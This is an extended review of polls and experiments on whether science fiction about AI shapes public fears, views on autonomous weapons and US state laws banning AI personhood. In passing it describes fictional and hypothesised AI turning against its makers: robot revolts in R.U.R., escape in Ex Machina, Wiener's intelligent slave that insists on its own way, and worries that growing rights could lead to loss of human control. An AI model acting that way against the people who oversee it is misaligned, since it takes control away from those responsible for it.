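In 2016 CBS News asked Americans whether they had seen any of several films about AI, including *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Only 19 per cent had seen none of them, according to Kelley and colleagues. Such a large audience makes it possible that the films influenced public opinion, but it also makes any influence harder to measure. A sample of 1,000 people would include only about 190 who had seen none of the films, and they would probably differ from the rest in other ways too.

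Another American survey, by the investment firm Blumberg Capital, asked where people get their information about AI. Fifty-eight per cent said movies, television and social media. This is weak evidence for the influence of fiction because the category is so broad. Television includes the news, and social media includes posts by AI researchers, so someone who has never watched a science fiction film could truthfully give this answer.

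In Britain, Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal tested how a nationally representative sample reacted to eight common narratives about AI, four hopeful and four fearful. Six of the eight, including some of the hopeful ones, made people more concerned than excited. The two exceptions were that AI would make life easier and that it would help people live longer. Kelley and colleagues note that Cave has argued that English-speaking countries tend to tell utopian or dystopian stories about AI, and that inaccurate stories could affect regulation.

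The British survey shows how people respond to these ideas when a researcher supplies them. It cannot show that they already had the ideas in mind or got them from fiction. A worker can fear replacement by a machine without having read *R.U.R.* It may be more revealing that a quarter of respondents, when asked what AI was, thought it meant robots. Films are an obvious source for that belief, though newspapers also often illustrate articles about software with pictures of robots.

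### How a question can bring in a film

A pollster can unintentionally prime people with fiction, even through the list of possible answers. If "robots taking over" is one of five options, some people who would never have thought of it on their own will choose it.

Wording matters a great deal, even in questions that don't mention fiction. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that AI "could potentially threaten human survival", a low bar, since even a remote danger is possible. YouGov asked a different sample whether they were concerned that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race, and 41 per cent were. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that when pollsters for the online magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters about the likelihood of extinction, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause it. Only 6 per cent named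 AI as one of their two most important issues.

A writer can choose 73 per cent to show that the public fears a robot apocalypse, or 27 or 6 per cent to show that it doesn't. The surveys used different samples and questions, and the YouGov question did not mention AI. But the results vary enough that any claim about fear and films has to start with the exact question asked.

Researchers can also bring in fiction when they sort people's answers into categories. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) uses press coverage as a stand-in for public opinion. Fast and Horvitz paid online workers to label more than 8,000 paragraphs about AI and robots from three decades of the *New York Times*. They illustrated one label, "loss of control", with "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios"; *Ex Machina* is a 2014 film in which a robot escapes from her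 maker. The share of AI articles with this label more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s.

That result does not prove that films like *The Terminator* shaped the newspaper's coverage. Fast and Horvitz's own example is a 2009 article about computer scientists debating whether to limit their research, and the label appeared only 231 times in thirty years. They also tracked the subject keywords that the newspaper attached to its articles. The link between AI and "science fiction" was strongest in the early 1990s, well before fear of losing control became common. If fiction had driven the fear, the two would probably have risen together.

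### "Killer robots" by another name

Critics of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots objected to its wording. Gregory McNeal wrote in *Forbes* that the campaigners relied on "scare tactics", and his main example was the phrase "killer robots". Charli Carpenter realised that a poll could test whether the phrase frightened people. If it did, those who heard it should be more hostile to the weapons than those who heard a duller phrase.

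In a YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans in May 2013, 55 per cent opposed autonomous weapons, including 39 per cent who were strongly opposed, according to the University of Massachusetts Amherst's *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013). Among serving members of the armed forces, opposition reached 73 per cent. They presumably knew more about weapons than most respondents did, so ignorance of the technology is unlikely to explain their answers.

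Carpenter randomly assigned half the respondents to read a question about weapons in dry military language and the other half to read one about "lethal robots". A later question asked about either the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots or "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons". She wrote on Duck of Minerva that the wording made almost no difference to the answers, and that any difference fell within the margin of error. She concluded that people fear the weapons rather than the label.

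This is good evidence against McNeal, but it has limits. The margin of error was 3.6 points for the whole sample, or roughly 7 points for a gap between two halves of it, so the poll could have missed a real effect of four or five points. Carpenter also compared two descriptions of the same thing, which showed that the phrase adds little to people's fear but did not show that films add little. Someone who reads "fully autonomous weapons" may picture the Terminator anyway, in which case the film would affect both halves equally and the comparison would miss it.

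Respondents' reasons help fill that gap. When she asked them to explain their views, they mentioned malfunctions, machines without a conscience, the difficulty of telling civilians from soldiers, and dictators who might use the weapons against their own people. Some feared losing control of machines with the power to kill. That is closer to a film plot, but it is also a reasonable fear about a weapon that nobody is directing.

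In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz defends a later survey in which he gave some respondents extra context. Without it, 48 per cent opposed autonomous weapons and 38 per cent supported them. Support rose when he presented the weapons as more effective than the alternatives or as a way to protect American troops. He inferred that opinion could still change, and that it was too early to say the weapons offended the public conscience. Public conscience matters legally because the Martens Clause, an old provision in the laws of war, appeals to "the dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule exists. Human Rights Watch had relied on the clause in arguing for a ban.

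Carpenter objected, again on Duck of Minerva, that Horowitz had given respondents only reasons to like the weapons. She said he would have been the first to object if she had told respondents to imagine weapons that "turned on their masters". She thought the best way to measure opinion was to ask a question without context and then invite respondents to explain their answers.

Horowitz replied that almost no question is neutral. A pacifist who opposes autonomous weapons may object to the weapons and not the autonomy, and a plain question would not reveal which. Many people also know too little about the subject to have a settled view, and some cannot explain their reasons. He added that he had told some respondents the weapons were no more effective than others, so not all of his contexts were flattering. He had left out weapons that performed worse because Carpenter had already shown that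 the public disliked them.

Carpenter and Horowitz were mostly measuring different things. Carpenter's plain question is a better guide to what people thought that week, while Horowitz's questions, which supplied context, are better for judging what people might think after a political campaign. A plain question avoids bringing up a film, but respondents may still have one in mind when they answer. Measuring a film's own effect would take an experiment or repeated interviews with the same people.

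The two surveys suggest that people's opinions of a weapon depend more on what they are told it does than on what it is called. Calling a weapon a killer robot made little difference, while telling people that it would save soldiers' lives made a noticeable one.

### Are the Japanese friendlier to robots?

If stories shape attitudes, countries with different stories should have different attitudes. Japan is the most common example. Its best-known fictional robots include Astro Boy, a heroic child, and Doraemon, a robot cat who helps a schoolboy. *My Boss the Computer* (Mantello, Ho and colleagues, 2021) repeats the common view that such characters have given Asians a more favourable picture of AI, while Western audiences learned about it from *The Terminator* and *WarGames*. These examples are selective, since citing R2-D2 and WALL-E would make Hollywood seem just as gentle.

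Mantello and colleagues also cite a contrary survey from 2007, in which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues compared attitudes to robots among nearly 500 people from several countries. The Americans were the most positive, and the Japanese and Mexicans were more negative. The national samples were small, so the exact ranking may not be reliable. Still, the result is the reverse of what the theory predicts, and *The Terminator* had by then been famous in the United States for more than twenty years.

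Mantello and colleagues' own survey fits the theory better. They asked 1,015 students at an international university in Japan about AI that recruits and monitors workers, including by reading their emotions. Sixty-four per cent of the Japanese students were trusting, as were 56 per cent of the South Koreans and 42 per cent of the Chinese. Among Europeans and North Americans, 75 per cent were worried or neutral, so about a quarter were trusting. But students at one university don't represent their countries, especially the Westerners, who had chosen to study in Japan. Trust in an automated manager may also have more to do with what people expect of employers than with cartoons.

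Recent international polling suggests that attitudes to AI vary by region, but it does not indicate that fiction is the cause. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Ipsos's *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* ranks Americans among the most pessimistic. Most Americans call AI's present impact on society mixed, while 35 per cent call it negative and 10 per cent positive.

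A figure for Asia as a whole is weak evidence about Japan, because it also covers countries with very different economies and films. Latin America is an even bigger problem for the theory, because people there are also enthusiastic and nobody credits that to a tradition of friendly robots. Some of the difference may come from the polling. Kelley and colleagues warn that online panels in Brazil, India and Nigeria do not represent the whole population, and that Indian respondents are especially likely to give answers they think will please.

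Bode and colleagues' survey doesn't support the theory either, since many of their Japanese respondents said stories about AI in war had not influenced them.

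## Does watching or reading such fiction change opinions?

A single poll can't show whether films change opinions, because people who already distrust machines may enjoy stories in which machines go wrong. Better evidence comes from panels, in which researchers question the same people at least twice, and from experiments that randomly assign who sees the film.

### What panels and experiments add

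A panel survey, which questions the same people more than once, gives good evidence of whether watching science fiction came before worrying about AI. Suppose two women give the same answer about AI in March, when one watches science fiction most evenings and the other never does. If the fan has become the more worried of the two by September, her new worry can't explain why she was already watching in March. But the women may differ in other ways. The fan may spend more time on websites where people argue about AI, and the arguments could have worried her rather than the films. Researchers can adjust for such differences only if they asked about them.

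Random assignment accounts for differences between participants, including those researchers didn't think of, and it can be combined with questions asked before and after. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants answer questions about AI, read a randomly assigned packet of articles and then answer again. The same design would work for testing the effect of a film.

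Experiments are limited because their treatments tend to be small. A researcher can show someone a picture of the Terminator for a few seconds, but can't randomly assign people to grow up without the film. Even people who avoid science fiction know its plots. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, and 50 of them brought up science fiction unprompted. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one student said. The comparison group in any experiment has therefore already absorbed some of what the researchers want to test, as in the poll on the phrase "killer robots".

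### Reminders of killer robots

After her interviews with campaigners, Charli Carpenter and her fellow political scientist Kevin Young tested whether reminding people of killer-robot films changes their opinions. They published the experiment in 2018 and summarised it in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and television series they had seen from a list of hits, including several about killer robots. Half answered these questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons and half afterwards, so only the first group had just been reminded of the films.

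The reminder made no significant difference across the whole sample. Neither did calling the weapons "killer robots", which matched the result of Carpenter's earlier poll. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and their opposition was stronger if the film questions came first. This was true only of the most devoted fans. Young and Carpenter call the effect among fans strong but give no figure for it in their summary.

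The order of the questions was random, so the reminder probably hardened the fans' opposition. But fandom was not randomly assigned, so the films may not be why fans are more opposed in general. Few respondents gave science fiction as a reason for their views, which fits Carpenter's earlier conclusion that people fear the weapons themselves.

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) reported a larger experiment that used pictures. They surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group also read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, a second read that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity", a third read both statements, and a fourth read neither.

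The researchers also randomly assigned people to see one of three sets of pictures or no picture. One set showed an Amazon smart speaker and the logo of Apple's assistant Siri, and another showed two friendly-looking household robots. The third, menacing set showed the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the robot villain of a 2015 Marvel film. Everyone then said how much they supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (strongly against AI) to 4 (strongly in favour).

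The pictures had no significant effect by themselves, but the sentences had a small one. Average support was 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence, 2.41 among those who read the frightening one, and 2.50 among those who read neither. Neither sentence changed support significantly compared with reading no sentence.

The pictures affected support only in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who got the hopeful sentence with pictures of the smart speaker and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among those who got the frightening sentence with Skynet and Ultron. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people who knew little about AI weren't sure how to interpret the pictures until they read the sentence.

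That gap of almost half a point overstates the effect of the pictures, because the text also differed between the two groups and they were the highest and lowest of sixteen. With about 120 people in each group, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 points between the extremes. The statistical test does suggest that picture and text have a real combined effect, but that effect accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Printing a picture of the Terminator above a neutral newspaper article about AI probably changes few minds, though it might add a little to the alarm if the article is already alarming.

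### How an average can hide two effects

Young and Carpenter found an effect among science fiction fans but not in the population as a whole. An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. A researcher recruits 1,000 people, of whom 200 are science fiction fans. Half of the fans and half of the others watch a clip from a menace story. The researcher then asks everyone whether the government should restrict AI.

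| Invented numbers | In favour, no clip | In favour, after the clip | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | +20 points |
| Non-fans | 200 of 400 (50%) | 184 of 400 (46%) | −4 points |
| Everyone | 240 of 500 (48%) | 244 of 500 (48.8%) | +0.8 points |

The clip made fans much more supportive of restrictions. It may also have made some non-fans less supportive, perhaps because they thought it was silly and took the danger less seriously. There are four times as many non-fans, so a small shift among them nearly cancels a large one among fans, and a researcher who looked only at the bottom row would wrongly conclude that the clip had no effect.

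The example also shows why results for small groups need caution. Among fans, the margin of error for the difference is about 14 points, so the rise of 20 is probably real. Among non-fans, it is about 7 points, so the fall of 4 could easily be chance. A researcher who keeps dividing the sample by age, sex, party and so on will eventually find a group that seems to react, even if the clip has no effect. Young and Carpenter's result is more believable than most of this kind because a list of titles can hardly remind people of films they have never seen.

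### Regular viewers, six months apart

The best panel evidence comes from the same survey as the picture experiment. In September 2020, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues re-interviewed 1,205 of the 1,936 participants for *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The two studies are therefore not independent, and anything odd about the original sample would affect both.

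In March they had asked people what first came to mind when thinking about AI. Eleven per cent mentioned science fiction. Only 35 people, fewer than 2 per cent, named *The Terminator* or Skynet, while 554 mentioned robots. People who often watched science fiction were more likely to mention it, but they were no more likely than others to describe AI as a danger. People who mentioned science fiction supported AI about as much as everyone else.

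Brewer and colleagues also asked how often people watched science fiction, followed technology news and talked about new technology with family, friends or colleagues. They checked whether these habits predicted a change in support for AI by September, measured on the same scale from 0 to 4. They adjusted for each person's support in March and for age, education, party and other characteristics.

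Science fiction viewing did not predict any overall change in support, but it did matter in combination with the other two habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, predicted support was 2.89 for regular science fiction viewers and 2.30 for non-viewers. Among people who didn't follow such news, the two scores were almost the same (2.40 and 2.33). Regular viewers who often talked about technology had a lower predicted score (1.77) than those who never did (2.65). Among non-viewers, talking made little difference.

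Brewer and colleagues attribute the first pattern to news about AI, which was more often hopeful than alarming at the time. In a sample of 114 stories, 55 per cent presented AI as progress and 33 per cent as a danger. Fans who followed the news may have come to see Hollywood's villains as far-fetched and its helpful machines as plausible. For the second, they suggest that menacing machines are better topics of conversation than helpful ones, so fans who talk a lot may keep reminding one another of the menace.

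Both explanations are reasonable guesses, but the survey did not record what people read or talked about. The striking scores are also for people at the extremes. For someone who watches science fiction, follows technology news and talks about technology nearly every day, the two patterns roughly cancel out. The published coefficients imply that this person's support would be about 0.2 points lower than that of someone with the same news and talking habits who watches no science fiction, a difference small enough to be sampling error. Adding all the combinations to the model raised the share of variation it explained from 48.5 to 49.3 per cent.

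The panel also measured exposure to science fiction in general. Someone who spent the summer watching *Star Trek*, with its kindly android Data, counted the same as someone who watched the *Terminator* films, so opposite effects from the two kinds of story could have cancelled out.

### Watching a whole film

A reminder or a picture is a poor substitute for watching a whole film. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed students a complete film, though one with no rebellion in it. *Robot & Frank* (2012) is about the friendship between an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and the robot that looks after him. Twenty-nine students, chosen at random, watched it, and the other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a film about a man who says he is building a time machine. Both groups answered questions about care robots straight after the film, and again online about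 sixteen days later.

The robot film gave students a much clearer idea of what such robots could do. On a five-point scale, they scored a full point higher than the comparison group after the film and 0.97 points higher two weeks later. But they were hardly more willing to use a robot for their own care or a relative's. That gap was 0.16 points after the film and 0.12 two weeks later, and either difference could easily be due to chance.

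With only 56 students, the experiment could have missed a real effect. The immediate result is compatible with anything from a drop of about a third of a point to a rise of about two-thirds. Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect route. The film made the idea of a care robot clearer, students with a clearer idea felt such robots fitted their principles better, and those students were more willing to use one. But only the choice of film was random, so the later steps are correlations, and students who already liked robots may have felt surer that they understood them. Appel and colleagues also suggest that a clearer picture of a technology can put some people off, which would help explain why willingness barely changed overall.

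They accept that a film about the dangers of human hubris might have had a more negative effect. Experiments show that darker fiction can change some political opinions. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories did not reduce trust in politics, although many had assumed they would.

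These experiments were not about AI, but they suggest a question that studies of AI fiction have neglected, which is whether a film can make an attack on a real data centre easier to excuse. Researchers usually ask whether such films make people want more regulation. In *Terminator 2*, however, the heroes blow up the laboratory whose research will lead to Skynet, and the audience is on their side.

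### Why the results conflict

Young and Carpenter found that science fiction fans were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people, while Brewer and colleagues found that fans were more supportive of AI if they followed technology news. Surveys on gene editing and on cloning for medical treatment have also found that science fiction viewers support these technologies more than other people do. So the genre can't simply make people fear technology or like it.

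Much of the conflict may come from differences in what the researchers asked. Young and Carpenter asked about machines that kill, while Brewer and colleagues asked about developing and funding AI in general. A fan can want more AI research and still oppose arming robots. Asking the same fans both sets of questions would be the simplest way to check this explanation.

The kind of story probably matters too. Young and Carpenter asked about particular titles, several with killer robots in them, whereas the panel question covered the whole genre. The kind of viewer probably matters as well, since the opinions of fans in the panel changed in different directions depending on their other habits. Timing is a weaker explanation. Young and Carpenter measured opinions within minutes, and Brewer and colleagues measured them after six months, but Appel and colleagues got nearly the same results on the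 same day and two weeks later.

In *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy*, Duan, Marof and Zaremohzzabieh reviewed nine studies from 2011 to 2023 and concluded that negative portrayals significantly increase fear of AI. That is hard to reconcile with the picture experiment, in which Skynet and Ultron had no effect on their own, or with the panel, in which regular viewers were no more likely to describe AI as a danger. Part of the explanation may be that fear is different from opinions on policy, since people who are frightened by a film about robots can still think that the government should pay for AI research.

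Audiences also seem to discount stories they find unrealistic. Appel and colleagues cite an experiment by David Rapp and others, who planted information in stories and then asked questions about the real world. People relied on the information less when the story was fantastical than when its setting was ordinary. Of the 60 students in Budapest, only two thought science fiction films highly realistic, and six thought them entirely unrealistic. Most believed the films exaggerated problems that could be real, and a few had become more positive about AI because they found the films relentlessly negative.

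Vicsek and Pinter distinguish what people can imagine from what they expect. They asked the students to describe a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what would probably happen. The bad futures were vivid and often came from films. One student's entire answer was "Like the Matrix!" The good futures were mostly vague, with robots doing the housework. Yet few students expected the disasters they described, at least within the next century. This fits Drezner's view that fiction shapes how people picture the danger, even if their worry comes from elsewhere.

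### Newer experiments

Nobody seems to have shown a large random sample of people a complete film about menacing AI and asked for their views on AI policy both straight afterwards and some weeks later, though this is the most obvious experiment. Recent researchers have mostly tested the effects of warnings, videos and conversations with chatbots instead.

In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published a study of warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe. People who saw such warnings remained just as alert to AI's present dangers, according to the University of Zurich. This counts against the common objection that these warnings and menace stories distract people from the harm AI already does, although films, unlike news warnings, are not presented as fact.

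Describing chatbots as companions can also change what people believe about the chatbots' minds, according to *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025). Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and colleagues told people what to expect before they used a chatbot. Scientific American reports that those who expected a caring AI had a more positive experience than those who expected one with bad intentions. If a few words can have this effect, years of stories about HAL and Skynet might too, but the experiment did not test that.

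*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations with a chatbot changed people's moral judgements and that the change was still present 14 to 16 days later. Only 47 people, mostly in their early twenties, completed the follow-up, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A chatbot also has an advantage over a film because it can respond to each person's objections.

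The closest recent experiment to a test of fiction is *The As-If Machine* (2026), in which people worked with an AI chatbot to write a personalised story about a policy risk that normally feels remote. The stories made the risks feel closer and also shifted opinions on policy, though less consistently. On the cybersecurity of satellites, opinions shifted by 0.54 standard deviations compared with reading a standard short scenario, and by 0.67 compared with a placebo task. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread. A shift of 0.67 would move someone from the middle of a group to above about three-quarters of it.) On science funding, the corresponding shifts were only 0.16 and 0.10, and the smaller one was not statistically significant.

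*The As-If Machine* suggests that people had firmer opinions about science funding. That topic had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security over the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of people's answers about it. The difference in effects might also come from the stories, since a hacked satellite is easier to dramatise than a smaller research budget. People with unfavourable attitudes to AI also responded to the stories.

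If settled opinions are harder to change, a film about AI in general may have less effect now than ten years ago. AI is constantly in the news, and American liberals and conservatives have begun to disagree about its dangers. Films may still have more influence on narrower questions that few voters have thought about, such as who should be able to order a company to shut down a model.

Familiarity with real AI may also change how people respond to fiction. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed half of their students in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and the other half in 2024 and 2025. Many in the earlier group had used nothing more advanced than Siri, and films were often their main source for picturing the future. The later group relied more on their own experience and talked more about misinformation and jobs. The two groups were made up of different students, so some of the change may reflect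 who took part. Some students thought chatbots showed that the films were exaggerated, while others found the films more plausible because chatbots were so fluent.

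## Have stories of enslaved machines advanced AI rights in law?

Liberation stories encourage audiences to see a machine as a slave with a just grievance. They do not appear to have advanced AI rights in law, since no legislature is known to have protected an AI system for its own sake. Saudi Arabia called a robot a citizen in 2017, but this had no visible legal consequences. Since 2022, four American states have passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI.

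### Slaves and strikers

The campaign for robot rights began in fiction. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, Helena visits the factory on behalf of the Humanity League, which objects to the exploitation of robots. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) quotes the scholar Seo-Young Chu, who points out that the idea of robot rights is as old as the word "robot". Čapek makes Helena slightly ridiculous by having her offer the League's help to the factory's human managers, whom she has mistaken for robots.

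The robots' grievance is more serious. At first they feel almost nothing, so they carelessly injure themselves at work. One of the scientists decides to make them feel pain, to protect the company's property. Later Helena has the robot Radius placed in the library so that he can read everything, and he refuses to go on working for people. Frederick Douglass described something similar in his 1845 autobiography, the best-known American slave narrative. His master stopped his reading lessons because he believed that a slave who could read would be unfit for slavery. Both works show education making servitude harder to maintain, though Čapek could have seen this without reading Douglass.

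Čapek also borrowed from the labour movement. Human workers smash the robots that have taken their jobs, and people arm the robots to suppress the workers. When the robots themselves revolt, they issue a leaflet in the name of their "first international organization", as a socialist party of the time might have done. *Blade Runner* keeps the theme of slavery but leaves out the labour conflict. Batty tells the policeman, who is hanging from a roof, that to be a slave is to live in fear.

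Comparing chatbots to enslaved people can demean those people by likening them to products. They were human beings, and slaveholders lied when they called them something less. The comparison also treats the unsettled question of whether software feels anything as settled. Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk argued in 2020 that the whole debate about robot rights draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, including exploited workers.

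This objection is strongest against people who apply the comparison to products now on sale, and weaker against Čapek, who was mostly writing about the people who profit from his robots. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson faced the same problem when she used the comparison for the opposite purpose. In "Robots Should Be Slaves" (2010), she argued that people should treat robots as property and avoid building any that they would owe anything to. She later accepted that nobody can use the word "slave" without invoking its human history.

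### How much scholars relied on fiction

Harris searched the text of 270 academic publications on whether artificial beings deserve moral consideration. The phrase "science fiction" appeared in 37.4 per cent of them and Asimov's name in 26.3 per cent. *Frankenstein* appeared in 11.1 per cent, *R.U.R.* in 7.0 per cent and *The Terminator* in 6.7 per cent. *Blade Runner* came last, with four publications, but Harris probably missed some by spelling the title as one word.

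Harris did not check these keyword counts by hand, so a passing joke counts as much as a chapter of analysis. Harris adds that *R.U.R.* deals directly with how people should treat robots, whereas *The Terminator* and *Star Wars* usually just supply a familiar example of a robot.

Hilary Putnam opened a 1964 paper by observing that robots in science fiction can be conscious, and he predicted that the "civil rights of robots" might become a real problem much faster than anyone expected. But his main interest was in how to talk about human minds. Robots were a useful borderline case, and he could have reached the same conclusions with a robot he invented himself.

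Norbert Wiener, a pioneer of the study of automatic control, wrote about slavery in 1960 without concern for the slave. He argued that an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that the more intelligent the slave is, the more he insists on doing things his own way. This was an early version of the worry about misalignment. Wiener set cruelty aside because he did not suppose that people would feel responsible for a machine's welfare. In the same volume, the philosopher Sidney Hook remarked that the situation in *R.U.R.* might someday happen.

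Harris identifies about a dozen influences, including science fiction, animal ethics, environmental ethics and research on how people respond to computers. Animal ethics probably contributed more to the arguments than fiction did, because it had already developed the principle that a being's capacity to suffer gives people a reason to protect it. Fiction gave philosophers vivid cases to which they could apply that principle.

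Companies gave lawyers a more practical model for AI personhood. *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI* (Kaste, 2026), an NPR radio report, includes an interview with Lawrence Solum, who wrote a pioneering article on the subject three decades ago. Solum said the law could recognise AI systems as legal persons for limited purposes, so that they could sue, own shares and write cheques. He would not hold today's models criminally liable, because they lack the capacities of a person in the moral sense.

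David Gunkel, who writes on the ethics of technology, told Kaste that some legal scholars want to revive Roman slave law for AI agents. A Roman slave was property but could trade with a fund that the owner set aside, and the owner's liability for those deals was generally limited to the fund. Applied to AI, this would work much like the compensation fund and limited liability that the European Parliament considered for robots in 2017. Helena's League would have opposed it because it would not benefit the agent. Kaste reports that the idea makes Gunkel uncomfortable.

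### Sophia's citizenship

Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference in Riyadh on 25 October 2017 that it had made a robot a citizen. The Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics built the robot, Sophia, which has a lifelike face and can hold a simple conversation, much of it scripted. When the interviewer on stage raised the dangers of AI, Sophia replied that he had been reading too much Elon Musk and watching too many Hollywood films.

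The announcement had no known legal effect. The Saudi government does not appear to have explained which rights or duties Sophia acquired, and there is no record of the robot using any. A citizen can normally own property, go to court and object to being sold or dismantled, but Hanson Robotics continued to own Sophia and exhibit it around the world.

Critics soon pointed out that the robot Sophia had appeared without a headscarf or a male guardian at a time when Saudi women faced strict rules on both, and that foreign workers who had spent decades in the country had little hope of citizenship. The government was trying to attract technology investors that week, so publicity is a much more likely motive than sympathy for machines.

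### Which states have banned AI personhood

Idaho's legislature passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects" (*Idaho Legislation*). North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to Tony Rost's essay *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). Tennessee became the fourth state in April 2026. The bill tracker FastDemocracy records votes of 26 to 6 and 93 to 2, apparently in the state's Senate and House.

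Oklahoma came close to enacting a ban. Its House passed the bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, and a Senate committee approved it the following month, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). The bill then stalled in the Senate. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said that many bills "got caught up in the Senate this year" and that he might bring back some of his ideas, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order for states* (2026).

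Ohio's House Bill 469 has made less progress. It had three committee hearings in October and November 2025, with no vote listed (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 469*). Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported on 9 November that legislators would probably miss their December deadline for regulating AI, so the bill is likely to lapse. In Kentucky, the Democrat Adrielle Camuel announced a proposal in September to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

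The bans grew mostly out of opposition to legal rights for nature. In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights. Three months later, the state representative Hunter Abell responded to what he called "a radical, anti-development agenda" with a bill to deny legal status to AI, the weather, atmospheric gases, astronomical objects and other non-human things. Rost writes that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied the same eleven categories from Utah's law. The Idaho statute also groups AI with animals and the environment, which suggests that legislators were thinking about river and animal rights at least as much as AI. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, has challenged Utah's law in court.

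Rost mainly objects that none of these laws expires or provides for a review as the science changes. In a survey he cites, the median estimate among 582 AI researchers was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within ten years. He proposes a ten-year limit, after which legislators would have to vote again. This would keep the ban in place for now without committing a state to a position on machines that nobody has built yet.

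### Liability, marriage and "Optimus"

The Ohio General Assembly's bill *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" and bar them from owning property, serving as company directors, or marrying a human or another AI system. The owner or user would be responsible for any harm an AI system caused, and the developer could be liable for a defect. A company could not escape liability just by calling its system "aligned" or "ethically trained".

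Thaddeus Claggett, the sponsor of Ohio's bill to ban AI personhood, wants courts to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind", according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). The Alliance for Secure AI supports the bill for the same reason. TechNet, whose members include leading AI firms, says existing law on defective products already covers the problem. Cory Scott of Cleveland State University disagrees because such law generally does not treat software as a product. He also warns that the bill's definition of AI is broad enough to include spellcheck.

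The liability rules would work without the declaration on sentience. Ohio already holds owners liable for dog bites without declaring dogs non-sentient. Claggett has a separate, religious reason for the declaration. He says humans are made in the image of God and machines are not, however well they imitate us. He added that a donkey's ability to speak would not make it human. He was probably thinking of the biblical story of Balaam's donkey, which is much older than *Frankenstein*.

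Sponsors elsewhere give a similar mixture of reasons. In Oklahoma Voice's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, Maynard said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. In Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors name no film but cite attempts to run chatbots for public office, companies with AI chief executives, and suicides among people attached to chatbots. One of them wanted a line between AI and "God-created life". In Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026), Maynard mentioned fiction only to concede that some of this "may seem like science fiction", then insisted that the concerns are real. Bernie Sanders did the same in the US Senate that month.

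Journalists and comedians were more interested in the weddings. Stephen Colbert made fun of Claggett on *The Late Show*, and Claggett answered with a news item about a Japanese woman who had just married her AI boyfriend. He also tried to play the subject down. The Daily Dot's *Proposed Ohio law would block AI from doing this one very human* quotes him as saying, "We're not talking about Optimus walking down the aisle to 'Here Comes the Bride.'" He said the bill was meant to stop companies blaming their AI programs.

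Claggett more likely meant Optimus, the humanoid robot that Tesla is developing, than Optimus Prime, the heroic robot of the *Transformers* films. In a similar remark in Futurism's *Wedding Rift*, he spoke of a robot that would be "on our streets here in a year or two", and explained that a spouse can gain the power to make financial or medical decisions for someone. Either way, he mentioned the robot bride or groom to say that the bill was about something else.

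The ban on AI company directors also addresses a real possibility. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, report that Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent would run alone. They oppose it because it would in practice give the agent a corporation's rights, and they fear that each new right would make the next harder to refuse until people lost control. They also doubt that current systems are conscious. They propose keeping a human in control of every AI system, which would prevent both a machine revolt and the liberation of machines.

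### Support for rights and for a ban

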